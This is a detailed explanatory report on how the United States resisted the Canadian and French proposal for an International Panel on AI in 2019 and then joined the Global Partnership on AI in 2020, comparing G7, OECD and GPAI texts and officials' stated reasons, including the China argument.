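# The United States and the G7 AI panel: resistance in 2019, entry into the Global Partnership on AI in 2020, and how the story is retold

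## What Canada and France proposed, 2018 to May 2019

In 2018 Canada and France proposed an International Panel on AI (IPAI), a standing body of experts that would study artificial intelligence for governments, much as a UN panel studies climate change. The United States was the only G7 member that stayed out of the project through 2019. It joined in 2020, after the project had become the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), and US officials cited China in explaining the decision.

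The G7 (Group of Seven) consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, with the European Union taking part. It has no founding treaty or permanent staff. Its members agree on joint statements, and the presidency rotates yearly. The country that holds it hosts the meetings and sets the agenda. Canada held the presidency in 2018 and France in 2019, so the panel's two sponsors could put it before the other five members two years in a row.

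Canada and France modeled the panel on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science for governments. The IPCC does no research of its own. Scientists review published studies and report the findings and how confident they are in them. Governments then approve the summary line by line.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is a Paris-based group of mostly rich democracies, with 36 members in 2019. It compares national policies and issues non-binding recommendations that governments often write into law. In May 2019 it adopted its own AI principles, with American support, six days after Canada and France published their plan for the panel.

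### From Macron's call to a draft declaration

The idea began as one item in France's national AI strategy, which President Emmanuel Macron presented in Paris on 29 March 2018 with €1.5 billion of public money. The French Ministry of Higher Education and Research's *Stratégie nationale de recherche en IA* (2018), a press dossier from that November, lists a "GIEC de l'IA" among the strategy's priorities. GIEC is the French acronym for the IPCC. The dossier describes the proposal as independent worldwide expertise that could inform democratic debate and monitor ethical questions. It comes last in a long list, after items such as doubling the number of AI students and building data-sharing platforms.

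Canada was working on AI through the G7 at the same time. The day before Macron's speech, innovation ministers from the seven countries had met in Montreal and agreed on a shared vision of "human-centered AI", according to *G7 nations agree on a 'common vision' for AI* (2018). On 7 June, just before the G7 leaders' summit at Charlevoix in Quebec, Macron and Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced a joint plan. In its text, Global Affairs Canada's *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the Canadian innovation minister, Navdeep Bains, and the French research minister, Frédérique Vidal, called for an "international study group" that would become a global point of reference for research results and best practices on AI. Government experts would form its core, joined by recognised experts from science, industry and civil society. The group "must be able to work independently",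 with a small permanent structure to support it. A task force would recommend its scope and governance by the end of the year and share the results within the G7. CIFAR, the institute that runs Canada's national AI strategy, welcomed the plan in *Canada and France make historic commitment to inclusive and ethical AI* (2018), which adds that the two leaders would invite other nations to join.

Macron went further in November, at the UN's Internet Governance Forum in Paris. In *IGF 2018 Speech by French President Emmanuel Macron* (Macron, 2018), he said that during France's 2019 G7 presidency he would lead the project to create an "equivalent of the renowned IPCC" for AI. He wanted it to have a large scope, with support from the OECD on innovation and from UNESCO on ethics. He spent most of the speech on the internet, arguing for regulation. He contrasted a "Californian" internet, run by unelected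 private companies, with a Chinese one dominated by the state, and called for a third way in which governments, companies and civil society would regulate together. He did not propose that the AI panel should regulate anything, but listeners in Washington would have heard both ideas in the same speech.

The project got its name and a mandate on 6 December 2018, at a one-day conference in Montreal. The G7 partners had chosen the roughly 150 participants, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *G7 Multistakeholder Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (2018). Under the mandate, which the office of the Prime Minister of Canada published, the panel would "support and guide the responsible adoption of AI" and produce reports and assessments at its members' request. It would also follow the work of the G7, the G20, the OECD and the UN, look for gaps and improve coordination.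 Its example themes included data access and privacy, the future of work, human rights, and "Equity, Responsibility and Public Good". The membership was still undecided. Mounir Mahjoubi, then the French secretary of state for digital affairs, expected both G7 and EU countries to take part, according to Engadget's *Canada and France will explore AI ethics with an international panel* (2018), which relayed a report in Technology Review.

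On 16 May 2019, after a meeting of G7 digital ministers in Paris, Bains and Cédric O, Mahjoubi's successor, released a draft declaration and an outline of the panel's organisation. The accompanying press release, the Government of Canada's *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use of artificial intelligence* (2019), lists expressions of interest from Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom, India, New Zealand and the European Union. Together with Canada and France, this included every G7 member except the United States. These were not formal commitments, and further talks on the panel's design were planned. But the two governments had already decided to launch the panel at the G7 leaders' summit in Biarritz that August, and France would host a "Global Forum on AI for Humanity" in October to help choose its first topics.

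### The planned structure and the values

The Government of Canada's *International Panel on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a one-page fact sheet marked "draft for discussion", outlines the panel and divides it into five parts.

| Part | Who would take part | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Annual high-level meeting | Not stated | Give the panel strategic direction |
| Steering committee | Representatives of states, industry, science and civil society | Oversee the panel together with the participating countries, meeting two or three times a year |
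| Secretariat | Not stated | Handle administration, contact with participants and relations with multilateral partners |
| Multistakeholder Experts Group Plenary | AI experts from different sectors and disciplines | Carry out the work plan and meet once a year to produce a report |
| Working groups | Not stated | Cover single topics, for example governance, innovation or development |

The fact sheet gives no budget, number of seats or rule for choosing the experts. The sponsors also had not fully settled how independent the panel would be. In June 2018 they had insisted that the group work independently, but by May 2019 a yearly high-level meeting was to steer it. The Canadian fact sheet has an "independent Secretariat", while the French edition, the Direction générale des Entreprises' *International Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, has only a "Secretariat". The difference may be only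 a slip between drafts, but it bears on whether the people who organise the panel's work answer to the governments that receive it, and an expert body's credibility usually depends on that.

Under the Government of Canada's draft *Declaration of the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), participants would not only send experts but also commit to ten shared values, including in their own development and use of AI. Several were general enough for almost any government to accept, such as innovation and growth, scientific collaboration, and trust and accountability. The more specific ones would commit participants to align their AI efforts with the UN's 2030 goals for sustainable development, work to close digital divides with a focus on developing countries and on women and girls, and encourage investment in open datasets, open models and open-source software "wherever possible".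 Participants would also promote democratic institutions, the rule of law, the free market and the freedom of the press, which would have made it awkward for China to sign. The declaration acknowledged that the values might conflict and left each participant to set its own priorities. It also provided for a review of the declaration and the governance structure within three years of the launch.

These proposals gave IPAI no power over its members, and it could not have obliged a state to pass a law or stopped a firm from releasing a product. Participating countries would undertake to "consider and advance" the panel's observations and conclusions, but a government that considered a report and then ignored it would have broken no rule. The published drafts contain no inspections, penalties or complaints procedure. They also set no rules for companies, which would provide expertise and have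 representatives on the steering committee.

The choice of the IPCC as a model mattered for what the panel might lead to. Like the proposed panel, the IPCC cannot bind anyone, but its reports helped lead to the Paris Agreement on climate change.

### The comparison with the IPCC

That history was central to the case for an IPCC for AI. In *AI & Global Governance*, a post for the United Nations University's policy research centre, Miailhe (2018), a co-founder of the think tank The Future Society, argued that companies and states were racing for a market in which the winner tends to take everything. A state that insisted on safety and privacy risked falling behind, so standards could fall everywhere. Countries also differed in the risks they would accept. Miailhe cited a 2017 survey by the consultancy PwC in which respondents in Nigeria, Turkey and South Africa were about twice as willing to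 let a robot perform major surgery on them as respondents in the United Kingdom, Germany and Belgium. Agreement on rules was therefore a long way off, but countries might agree on facts sooner. An IPCC for AI could supply "a solid base of facts and benchmarks" from which to start negotiations, as the climate panel had done.

Miailhe did not think the IPCC model was perfect. Critics had faulted the IPCC for stating certainty imprecisely, letting value judgments into its assessments, and being insensitive to political and cultural context. An AI panel would face the same problems and a messier literature, since much writing on AI appears outside peer-reviewed journals and some of it is fear-mongering. The post mentions speed only in passing, but it took 27 years to get from the IPCC's founding in 1988 to the Paris Agreement in 2015, which is too slow for a technology that changes every few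 months.

In the week of the Montreal conference, the Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, published Eline Chivot's case against the panel, *French Proposal for an "IPCC of AI" Will Only Set Back Global Cooperation on AI*. Chivot argued that the IPCC model suits climate science because there is an objective truth for scientists to find, but that no literature review can determine how much economic disruption a country should accept in exchange for technical progress. Chivot also thought the panel redundant, since the UN already had a centre for AI and robotics and the EU had its own expert group on AI ethics. The paper recommended that the G7 fund research and connect laboratories instead.

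Chivot's objection about objective truth is sound for part of the mandate. Experts cannot report a scientific consensus on equity or the public good, because none exists. They can report how many firms use AI, which jobs it is changing and how often a given type of system fails, and the mandate also covered such matters, under headings like the future of work and the adoption of AI. Climate assessment involves values too, as Miailhe's list of complaints shows. The objection is therefore much stronger against the ethical side of the project than against assessing evidence. But the sponsors could not easily drop the ethical side, because Macron had told the Internet Governance Forum that there could be no genuine IPCC for AI without ethical reflection.

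The panel that Canada and France drafted was closer to a standing policy forum with a research arm than to the IPCC. Like the IPCC, it would have had experts from many countries, working groups, and reports written for governments, but it differed in most other ways. The IPCC sets out options and avoids recommending any, whereas IPAI was to "guide AI policy development", share best practices and convene other initiatives. Industry and civil society would have sat on IPAI's steering committee, while the IPCC is run by governments. Countries joining IPAI would also have had to endorse a list of political values, which the IPCC does not require. The joint statement of June 2018, the December mandate, the draft declaration and the fact sheet do not mention the IPCC. The comparison came from Macron and the French government, and journalists and commentators took it up.

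In August 2025 the UN General Assembly established a body closer to the climate model, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members are to publish a yearly assessment of the technology's opportunities, risks and impacts, according to Leila Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington.

### The OECD AI Principles

On 22 May 2019, also in Paris, 42 countries adopted the OECD AI Principles: the organisation's 36 members plus Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. More than 50 experts from governments, business, universities, trade unions and civil society had advised on the text. It contains five principles for AI, covering inclusive growth, human-centred values, transparency, safety and accountability, and five recommendations for governments, including on research funding, worker training and international cooperation. The principles are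 not legally binding, but the OECD (2019) noted that its earlier privacy guidelines, also non-binding, underlie many privacy laws in the United States, Europe and Asia.

The United States signed the principles, and Michael Kratsios, then President Donald Trump's deputy assistant for technology policy and soon afterwards US chief technology officer, announced American support in Paris, as reported in Next TV's *Trump Administration Backs International AI Stewardship Principles*. In a copy of the speech on LittleSis, a website that tracks powerful people and organisations, Kratsios said that American officials had helped to draft the principles in both G7 and OECD meetings, and that research should come before any talk of regulation. The White House did not automatically support its allies' proposals, and that same month it declined to support the Christchurch Call, an international pledge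 against online extremism, as Fortune (2019) noted.

The United States said it favored the OECD because of its membership. Writing for the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency in *U.S. Joins with OECD in Adopting Global AI Principles*, Alexander (2019) said that many groups were working on AI policy, but the OECD was unique because its members share democratic values and a commitment to innovation. The United States could therefore "promote a pro-innovation agenda" there. An unnamed OECD official gave a less flattering explanation in National Observer's *Forty-two countries adopt principles for artificial intelligence* (2019), saying that the Americans wanted to keep some control over international agreements on technology and worried that Europe had been setting the world's rules since its data protection law, the GDPR. This is one official's interpretation of US motives, but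 it does not contradict Alexander's account.

The OECD principles and the draft IPAI declaration both include human-centred values, transparency, accountability and broadly shared growth. Canada and France wanted their panel to be a "global reference point on AI", and the OECD's secretary-general, Angel Gurría, introduced the principles in similar terms, as "a global reference point for trustworthy AI".

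Supporters of the panel could answer that its experts would gather evidence on whether anyone was meeting the aims set out in the principles, and that the December mandate had listed the OECD among the bodies whose work IPAI would draw on. But OECD staff were already preparing practical guidance on how to apply the principles, and according to the National Observer, the organisation would be able to monitor and compare the progress of the 42 signatories.

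## The American objections, May 2019 to January 2020

The G7's digital ministers met in Paris on 15 May 2019, a week before the OECD adopted its AI principles. The United States took part in their discussion of IPAI's aims and how to achieve them. The G7's *Chair’s Summary* lists the same seven expressions of interest that Canada and France made public the next day. The United States is not on the list, and the summary gives no reason. Australia and Chile also attended and are not listed, so the omission shows only that the United States had not expressed interest. A chair's summary is also the host's account, in this case France's, and the other participants do not sign it.

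The ministers left further talks on the panel to the sherpas, the officials who negotiate for the leaders before a summit. In a Canadian government press release the next day, the French digital minister, Cédric O, said that France had been working with Canada to bring in other countries, "especially within the G7". By then the United States was the only G7 country they had not brought in.

The American preference for the OECD was public by July 2019, more than a month before the G7 leaders met in Biarritz. In Science|Business' *Step by step, world leaders strive to find consensus on AI development* (2019), an unnamed State Department official called the OECD "our preferred venue" for further work on AI, because it is an economic organisation and not a security one. The official saw no need for an international treaty. The OECD was about to set up an observatory to gather knowledge about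 AI and compare national policies, which Washington strongly backed. The official's quoted remarks do not mention IPAI, but Canada and France were leading a group of countries that wanted a new international structure to oversee AI and warn of problems, and the French government intended to raise it at the summit.

### Paragraph 8 of the Biarritz Strategy

Canada and France had planned to launch the panel at Biarritz. Instead it received one sentence in paragraph 8 of the G7's *Biarritz Strategy for an Open, Free and Secure Digital Transformation* (2019). The G7 leaders, including President Trump, issued the strategy on 26 August with the leaders of Australia, Chile, India and South Africa. They "acknowledge" the Global Partnership on AI, which they describe as a Canadian and French proposal, alongside "other related initiatives", but do not establish it, join it or promise it money.

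Much of the rest of the paragraph comes from the mandate that the Canadian Prime Minister's office published in December 2018, including whole phrases. The mandate assigned the tasks to the panel, but in the Biarritz text the leaders either assign them to themselves or leave them out.

| Subject | Mandate, December 2018 | Biarritz Strategy, August 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding AI | The panel will "support and guide the responsible adoption of AI" | The leaders see a need to "support and guide the responsible development of AI" |
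| Values | AI should be human-centric and grounded in human rights, inclusion, diversity, innovation and economic growth | The same list, without "human-centric" |
| Research and best practices | The panel can become a global point of reference for understanding and sharing them | The leaders "will continue to explore ways" to understand and share them |
| Other AI initiatives | The panel convenes them | The leaders explore ways to bring them together |
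| Policy | The panel's analysis will "guide AI policy development" | Not mentioned |
| Reports | The panel produces them at its members' request | Not mentioned |
| OECD | One of several bodies whose work the panel will follow | The leaders welcome its willingness to support their work on AI |

A government that disliked the panel could accept the Biarritz version without conceding anything. It no longer includes the clause about guiding policy, which came closest to what Washington feared. The most approving verb in the paragraph, "welcome", refers to the OECD, Washington's preferred venue.

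The French text is even more noncommittal than the English. The G7's *Stratégie de Biarritz pour une transformation numérique ouverte, libre et sûre* (2019) uses "prenons note" ("take note") for the partnership, a phrase diplomats use for things they neither endorse nor reject. The English version uses "take note" in an earlier paragraph, about a G7 mechanism against foreign interference, so its drafters had the phrase available and chose "acknowledge" for GPAI, though neither verb makes a country a member.

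The promise to "continue to explore ways" was also easy to keep. The G7 Research Group, a University of Toronto project that checks whether governments keep their summit promises, gave all seven countries and the EU full marks for it (Byrd 2020, *2019 G7 Biarritz Summit Final Compliance Report*). A government needed to act on three of four points: understanding AI issues, sharing results, sharing best practices and helping to develop international best practices. It did not have to join GPAI. The assessment ran until November 2020, months after the United States had joined, so the American score is weak evidence of how the country acted in 2019.

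The sponsors described the summit more favourably. According to the office of the Prime Minister of Canada (2019), Trudeau "advanced" a new partnership that Canada and France had created and had developed with other countries and the OECD. A month later Bertrand Pailhès, who coordinated France's AI strategy, told a parliamentary committee that an agreement to create the body had come out of Biarritz, with support from G7 members. The transcript, the Assemblée nationale's *Audition de M. Bertrand Pailhès, coordonnateur national de la stratégie d’intelligence artificielle* (2019), contains no mention by him of an American objection. Both men had reason to present the summit as a success, and "support" from G7 members does not necessarily mean support from all of them.

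No known source from 2019 shows an American official objecting to the project at Biarritz itself. The Americans may have objected in the sherpas' talks, which are confidential. Paragraph 8 reads like a compromise with a reluctant government, but this is an inference from its wording.

### The new name

Between May and August 2019 the International Panel on AI became the Global Partnership on AI. The Biarritz Strategy uses the new name without explaining it, and neither Trudeau's office nor Pailhès explained it.

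Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI* (2024), a commentary on GPAI's history, attributes the name change to the Trump administration's wish to avoid any association with the IPCC and climate change. This motive is plausible, since the old name shared the word "panel" with the IPCC and Trump had announced in 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, but the commentary cites no document for it. The commentary also presents the new name as a result of American membership in 2020, although GPAI had used it since Biarritz, and dates the Canadian and French G7 presidencies a year too early.

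Brookings could still be right about the motive, even if its date is wrong. The sherpas were discussing the panel that summer, and the sponsors may have changed its name to get the project into a text that Trump would accept. No known document from 2019 confirms this. If the new name was a concession, it did not get the United States to join that year. The French also did not give up the comparison with the IPCC, since in September Pailhès was still calling GPAI the "GIEC de l'intelligence artificielle", the IPCC of AI.

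### Preparations without the United States

The other six G7 members continued the project, with Canada and France doing most of the work. On 6 September, the Canadian and Quebec governments announced a centre of expertise in Montreal to support GPAI. Canada committed 10 million Canadian dollars over five years and Quebec another 5 million, according to Byrd. France hosted the Global Forum on AI for Humanity in Paris from 28 to 30 October. Pailhès expected 300 scientists to attend and help shape a work programme for 2020.

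The forum was closely connected with GPAI but preceded it. NaCTeM's *Prof Tsujii attends dinner with Presdent Macron* (2019), a notice from a British text-mining centre whose scientific adviser attended, calls the forum GPAI's "formal launch pad" but describes GPAI itself as "forthcoming". Science|Business' *France and Canada move forward with plans for global AI expert council* (2019) reports that French and Canadian officials were still drafting the blueprint three weeks later. They planned to start from the OECD, Montreal and Paris, and other organisations might join later. The plan was therefore still unfinished when American officials explained their objections to it in January 2020.

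### Parker's objections

The fullest record of the American objections is a January 2020 Wired article by Tom Simonite. Lynne Parker, the deputy US chief technology officer, made the American case, arguing that GPAI would create needless bureaucracy (Simonite's paraphrase), that it was "too heavy-handed" (Parker's words), and that it would duplicate the work of the OECD.

Northeastern University's *The G7 wants to regulate artificial intelligence* (13 January 2020) reports that American leaders, including Parker, thought the proposal "appears overly bureaucratic" and could hold back AI development at American technology companies. This too is a paraphrase, and the university's writer may have taken it from Wired. No American, French or Canadian source from 2019 has been found that uses the word "bureaucratic" about the project. The charge of bureaucracy therefore dates from January 2020,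 about five months after Biarritz, and rests on two journalists' summaries of what officials thought. The preference for the OECD is older and better documented, because the State Department official had stated it in July.

The complaint that GPAI would be bureaucratic had some force for governments. The May 2019 fact sheet set out five separate parts for a body with no published budget, and the centre in Montreal then added another office. Brookings later found that having separate centres in Montreal and Paris made the working groups hard to fund, because governments can rarely give money to another government, and that uncertain finances led to frequent staff turnover. The drafts set no rules for companies, so companies faced no comparable burden, and it is hard to see how the plan's committees could have slowed American developers.

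The charge of heavy-handedness looks weaker in light of the drafts, which gave the panel no power over governments or companies. Kay Mathiesen, a philosopher at Northeastern who works on information ethics, argued in the university's article that the G7 could not suddenly impose regulations on American industry. Mathiesen also said the claim that joining a research and advisory group would put the United States behind "doesn't hold a lot of water".

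This reply is right about legal powers, but non-binding texts can still have influence. Andrew Wyckoff, the OECD's director for science and technology, told Science|Business that the organisation's AI recommendations were non-binding but represented "a political commitment, with moral suasion". Under the draft declaration of May 2019, IPAI's participants would also have made a political commitment to values they would apply in their own use of AI. An administration that wanted as little regulation as possible therefore had reason to care who would write the next recommendations.

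The American objection cannot have been to non-binding commitments in general, because the United States had accepted the OECD principles, which also ask governments to act. The OECD normally decides by consensus, so Washington can block a text there, whereas Canada and France had designed the new body and were setting up its offices. According to Brookings, the two countries saw the panel as a check on the American approach, which favoured the market. Washington was not alone in worrying about an expert body that would steer governments. According to the same commentary, some large European governments agreed that officials should make AI policy in places like the OECD and the European Commission, and that GPAI should help put it into practice. The experts who joined GPAI had expected to recommend policy themselves.

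Michael Kratsios, the US chief technology officer, later acknowledged that the administration was generally sceptical of multilateral agreements, according to the South China Morning Post's *US will join G7 artificial intelligence pact, citing threat from China*. So some of the resistance may have had little to do with the plan's details.

Duplication was the strongest of the three objections. The OECD was planning an observatory to collect knowledge about AI and compare policies, and the December mandate gave the panel much the same job of sharing research and best practices. France and Canada responded by working with the OECD. Trudeau's office named it among the partners that had helped develop GPAI, and Pailhès spoke of an agreement between Canada and the OECD. The mandate had also promised that the panel would look for gaps in what others were doing. This made open rivalry less likely,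 but France and Canada did not identify a task that the OECD could not do alone. GPAI's later history supports the American view. According to Brookings, the OECD produced practical tools, such as a definition of AI and a system for classifying it, while GPAI's experts were frustrated and produced few useful results. In July 2024 the OECD's secretary-general announced that GPAI would merge with the OECD's own work on AI.

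### Cédric O and the Chinese model

Cédric O answered the Americans by pointing to China. He told Wired in January 2020 that if countries did not want a Chinese model in the West, with AI used to control the population, "you need to set up some rules that must be common". The Next Web, which quotes these remarks in *US joins G7 AI alliance to counter China's influence* (2020), took them as a warning that American absence would help China export its authoritarian approach.

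The argument appealed to a rivalry that the Trump administration took seriously, but it fitted GPAI badly. The planned body could not make common rules and could at most help governments agree on facts and values, after which they would have to write the rules elsewhere. By defending the project as a route to rules, O also gave some support to the American suspicion that regulation would follow. Mathiesen had reassured the Americans that GPAI could not regulate, while O argued that they should join because the West needed regulation. The two positions are compatible if GPAI was a first step towards common rules, but Washington was trying to avoid such a step.

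Shared principles also did not separate democracies from China as clearly as O's argument required. In June 2019 the leaders of the G20, which includes China and Russia, endorsed AI principles drawn from the OECD's. Science|Business described the United States and China as an "odd couple" in the international talks because both stressed economic growth and national autonomy. The draft IPAI declaration, with its commitments to democratic institutions and a free press, would have separated democracies from China more clearly than the G20 text did, but it would not have stopped anyone from buying Chinese surveillance equipment.

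Mathiesen argued for joining on more practical grounds. If the United States took part from the beginning, it could still argue for its own balance between innovation and privacy. Staying out would not stop the other six, and a public backlash over products such as facial recognition could slow American companies more than an advisory group would. The case for joining was even stronger because the United States was taking over the G7 presidency in 2020.

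The White House was already citing the Chinese example itself. On 7 January 2020 it proposed principles for regulating AI in the American private sector and promoted them with an opinion article on Bloomberg's website. The White House's *AI That Reflects American Values* (2020), a notice of that article, refers to the rise of "technology-enabled authoritarianism in China and elsewhere" and rejects the idea that people must choose between freedom and technology. It does not mention GPAI. At that point the administration was responding to China with American principles and urging its European allies not to overregulate.

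## Why the United States joined in May and June 2020

The United States took over the G7 presidency in January 2020, the same month Wired published Parker's objections. In late May, at a ministers' meeting hosted by the White House, the G7 announced it would launch GPAI with the United States as a member. Michael Kratsios, the US chief technology officer, explained the decision in a newspaper article and several interviews. He talked mostly about China, but he also said the early plan had leaned too far towards regulation and that negotiations had made the United States comfortable with it.

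### The announcement and the launch

Bloomberg's *U.S. Will Join G-7 AI Pact, Citing Threat From China* (2020) reported the news on Wednesday 27 May, drawing on an interview with Kratsios. The Wall Street Journal published an article by him the same day. In the opening, which appears on the White House page *Artificial Intelligence Can Serve Democracy* (2020), he praised American uses of AI against the coronavirus, such as a tool for detecting infection in CT scans, and accused China of using AI to violate rights. He wrote that the American presidency of the G7 offered "a critical opportunity" to shape the technology around shared values, and that the ministers would therefore agree the next day to launch GPAI. In a later passage, quoted in *Michael Kratsios on G7’s Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (Edwards, 2020), he promised that members would begin by using AI to speed up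 drug discovery, improve diagnosis and support telehealth.

The G7 science and technology ministers met by video on 28 May to discuss Covid-19. Kratsios and Kelvin Droegemeier, the director of the White House science office, led the meeting, according to a press release on the site of IEEE-USA, an engineers' association. In their declaration (G7, 2020), the ministers listed five things they "intend" to do together. Launching GPAI was fourth, after sharing supercomputers and before improving broadband. They credited the idea to the Canadian and French presidencies, gave the partnership an initial focus that included the pandemic, and did not mention China.

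GPAI began on 15 June with fifteen founding members: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Mexico, New Zealand, Singapore, Slovenia, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. According to the footnotes in GPAI's *Joint Statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the EU had not yet completed its formal accession, and the process of setting up a secretariat at the OECD was "in its final stages".

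Sources disagree about when the United States joined because it committed itself publicly on 28 May but became a founding member when GPAI launched on 15 June, the date given by the OECD (2020). The ministers declared only an intention on 28 May, and Kratsios told Fox News that day that the official launch was still several weeks away. Inside Global Tech's *White House Hosts G7 Science and Technology Ministerial on COVID-19* (2020) treats the declaration as the moment of entry, and Global Government Forum's *US abandons boycott of global AI partnership* (2020) gives 28 May as the date of GPAI's formal launch.

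### The argument about China

Kratsios gave his fullest explanation to the Associated Press on 28 May, in a story that Manufacturing Business Technology ran as *US Joins International AI Panel*. He argued that democracies needed common principles to counter China's habit of "twisting technology" at the expense of civil liberties. The reporter paraphrased this argument, so only the quoted words are certainly his. The reporter then quoted him in full as saying that Chinese companies were trying to shape international standards on facial recognition and surveillance at the United Nations.

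His other example was the pandemic. In the Wall Street Journal, he wrote that the Chinese Communist Party was "reportedly" using AI to find and punish critics of its response, and to assign people color codes that decided who could go out and who had to quarantine. In the Fox News version, he stated the punishment of critics as fact, without the word "reportedly."

He had been making the general argument for at least half a year. On 7 November 2019, at the Web Summit, a technology conference in Lisbon, he said that the Chinese government had "built an advanced authoritarian state by twisting technology", according to The Hill's *Trump tech chief criticizes Chinese surveillance in first major international remarks*. He also said that technological leadership from democratic nations had "never been more of an imperative", and he used almost the same sentence with Fox News in May 2020. In Lisbon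 he was mainly asking European governments to keep Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, out of their 5G networks. Verdict reports that he compared letting Chinese companies into 5G and AI with letting China into the World Trade Organization, which he thought had badly damaged American companies.

The United States was outside GPAI when Kratsios gave that speech, the week after France hosted the preparatory forum in Paris. He told the Europeans that America could not resist China without them, but he also rejected "innovation-killing regulations", as MeriTalk (2019) reported. Two months later Parker was still objecting to the project. The administration held these views about China while it was staying out, so they cannot by themselves explain why it changed its mind.

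Some summaries of Kratsios's position use the word "techno-authoritarianism", but it does not appear in any of his known remarks on GPAI or in Lisbon. The closest phrase from the time is in the headline "China Exporting Tech Authoritarianism", on a reprint of *US Tech Official*, AP's report on his Lisbon speech. In the report itself, he says that China's government "continues extending its authoritarianism abroad". The White House had written of "technology-enabled authoritarianism" in January 2020, so the term fairly summarizes the administration's view, but it should not be quoted as his.

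The argument fitted GPAI as poorly as Cédric O's similar one had in January. Kratsios said in the same interview that GPAI would not set standards, so it could not offer an alternative to the Chinese proposals. Washington did have a reason to care who wrote UN standards, because a standard adopted there can help companies whose products already meet it to sell them abroad.

ETCentric's *U.S. Joins Global Partnership on AI to Check China’s Power*, a summary of the Bloomberg interview, reports that Kratsios compared GPAI with an earlier American effort on 5G, in which the United States and 31 other countries agreed on security standards that warned against certain suppliers. It describes both initiatives as meant "to set limits on Chinese companies seeking to expand abroad", a phrase that may be Bloomberg's and not his. GPAI's founding statement sets no limits on any company.

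### Whether China could have joined

Kratsios told Fox News that China "will not be able to join this organization" because it did not meet the standards of GPAI's principles. GPAI's membership rules were less definite. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2021) described membership as "open to all countries", but an applicant had to endorse the values in the OECD AI Principles. A steering committee of government and non-government representatives then assessed the applicant's record on responsible AI and human rights and made a recommendation. The member governments decided by a two-thirds majority.

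China could probably have met the condition on paper, since it had already endorsed, through the G20, principles drawn from the OECD's. The 2019 draft declaration would have been harder for China to sign because it included a commitment to a free press. In practice, the vote would have kept China out, because the founding members included the United States and many of its allies. The current list of members on the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance* page does not include China but does include Saudi Arabia, so the condition on shared values has not kept out every authoritarian government.

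China was not a member of the Global Partnership on AI and, according to Kratsios, could not join. Global Government Forum was therefore wrong to write that American officials had apparently concluded that staying out would give China too much influence "in the group".

### What changed in the plan

Kratsios told Fox News that the Trump administration had hesitated because it found the early plan "overly focused on regulation" and too little concerned with research, development and commercialisation. AP reported him as saying that a year of negotiations and changes to the group's scope had led the United States to join. His quoted words are more cautious. He said "we worked very hard to make it clear" that GPAI "would not be a standard-setting or policy-making body". Negotiators could have made that clear without changing the plan, so the reported claim that the scope changed has to be checked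 against the texts.

The table compares the Canadian and French plans with GPAI's founding statement and its internal rules, the *Terms of Reference*. GPAI's council approved this version of the rules in November 2022, so some clauses may have been added after the United States decided to join.

| Subject | Plans of 2018 and 2019 | GPAI |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | A global point of reference for research results and best practices | To "bridge the gap between theory and practice" through research and applied work (2020) |
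| Policy | Analysis to "guide AI policy development" (2018) | Evidence for policy, with "policy leadership" left to the OECD (2020); no work on "high-level AI norms or policy" (2022) |
| Technical standards | No power to set them | No power to set them |
| Values | A separate list of ten (2019) | Human rights and democratic values "as elaborated in the OECD Recommendation on AI" (2020) |
| Topics | Examples included privacy, the future of work, human rights, and "Governance, Laws and Justice" (2018) | Responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation (2020) |
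| Secretariat | Host not named (2019) | At the OECD in Paris, alongside centres of expertise in Montreal and Paris (2020) |

Kratsios was ruling out a power to set standards that Canada and France had never proposed for the panel. Neither the 2018 mandate from the office of the Prime Minister of Canada nor the Government of Canada's draft declaration of 2019 would have let the panel write standards. Kratsios may still have wanted the limit in writing, since a body that aims to be a global point of reference can acquire influence that its founding documents do not give it.

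GPAI had a narrower policy role than the one planned for the panel. The 2018 mandate had the panel conducting analysis to guide policy, whereas GPAI's founding statement made it responsible for "scientific and technical work" and left policy to the OECD. By 2022, the terms of reference excluded developing norms or policy, as well as national defence, from GPAI's work, though they let the expert groups make practical recommendations and the ministers issue public ones. But the clause on guiding policy was already gone from the G7 text at Biarritz in August 2019, nine months before the United States joined.

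Washington gained more from the change of values. The founding statement contains nothing like the draft's passages on press freedom, gender equality or open-source software, nor the promise to "consider and advance" the experts' conclusions. It relies on the OECD AI Principles, which American officials had helped to write. The OECD's *The Global Partnership on AI takes off*, a blog post from GPAI's first meeting in 2020, points out that countries commit to the values in those principles when they join GPAI. The project Parker had criticised for duplicating the OECD's work would therefore spread the principles to countries that had not yet signed them.

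Putting the secretariat at the OECD also dealt with the complaint about duplication. According to ETCentric's summary, Bloomberg reported that the United States had held back partly because it feared a conflict between the new group and the OECD's framework. However, Macron had announced the arrangement in October 2019, according to the French Chamber of Commerce in Singapore's *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members*. Wired published Parker's complaint about duplication more than two months later. Perhaps Washington wanted the details settled first, and the OECD was still finalising them in June 2020. Or Parker may have been repeating an objection that the sponsors had already partly met.

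The working group on innovation and commercialisation closely matches Kratsios's complaint, down to the word "commercialisation". The Canadian fact sheet of May 2019 had already listed innovation as a possible topic, and the draft declaration had included it among the ten values, but neither mentioned commercialisation. The Americans may have asked for it, but no published document shows who did, and according to the OECD's blog post, the group was assigned to the centre in Paris.

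Other parts of the plan barely changed. GPAI's declared mission rests on the same five values as the 2018 mission statement, from human rights to economic growth. The organisation did not become simpler either. GPAI's *General Introduction* (2020), a slide deck from November, shows a council, a steering committee, a plenary of experts, four working groups, a pandemic subgroup, a secretariat and two centres of expertise. This is more than the 2019 fact sheet proposed, so if bureaucracy was a serious objection, the United States dropped it.

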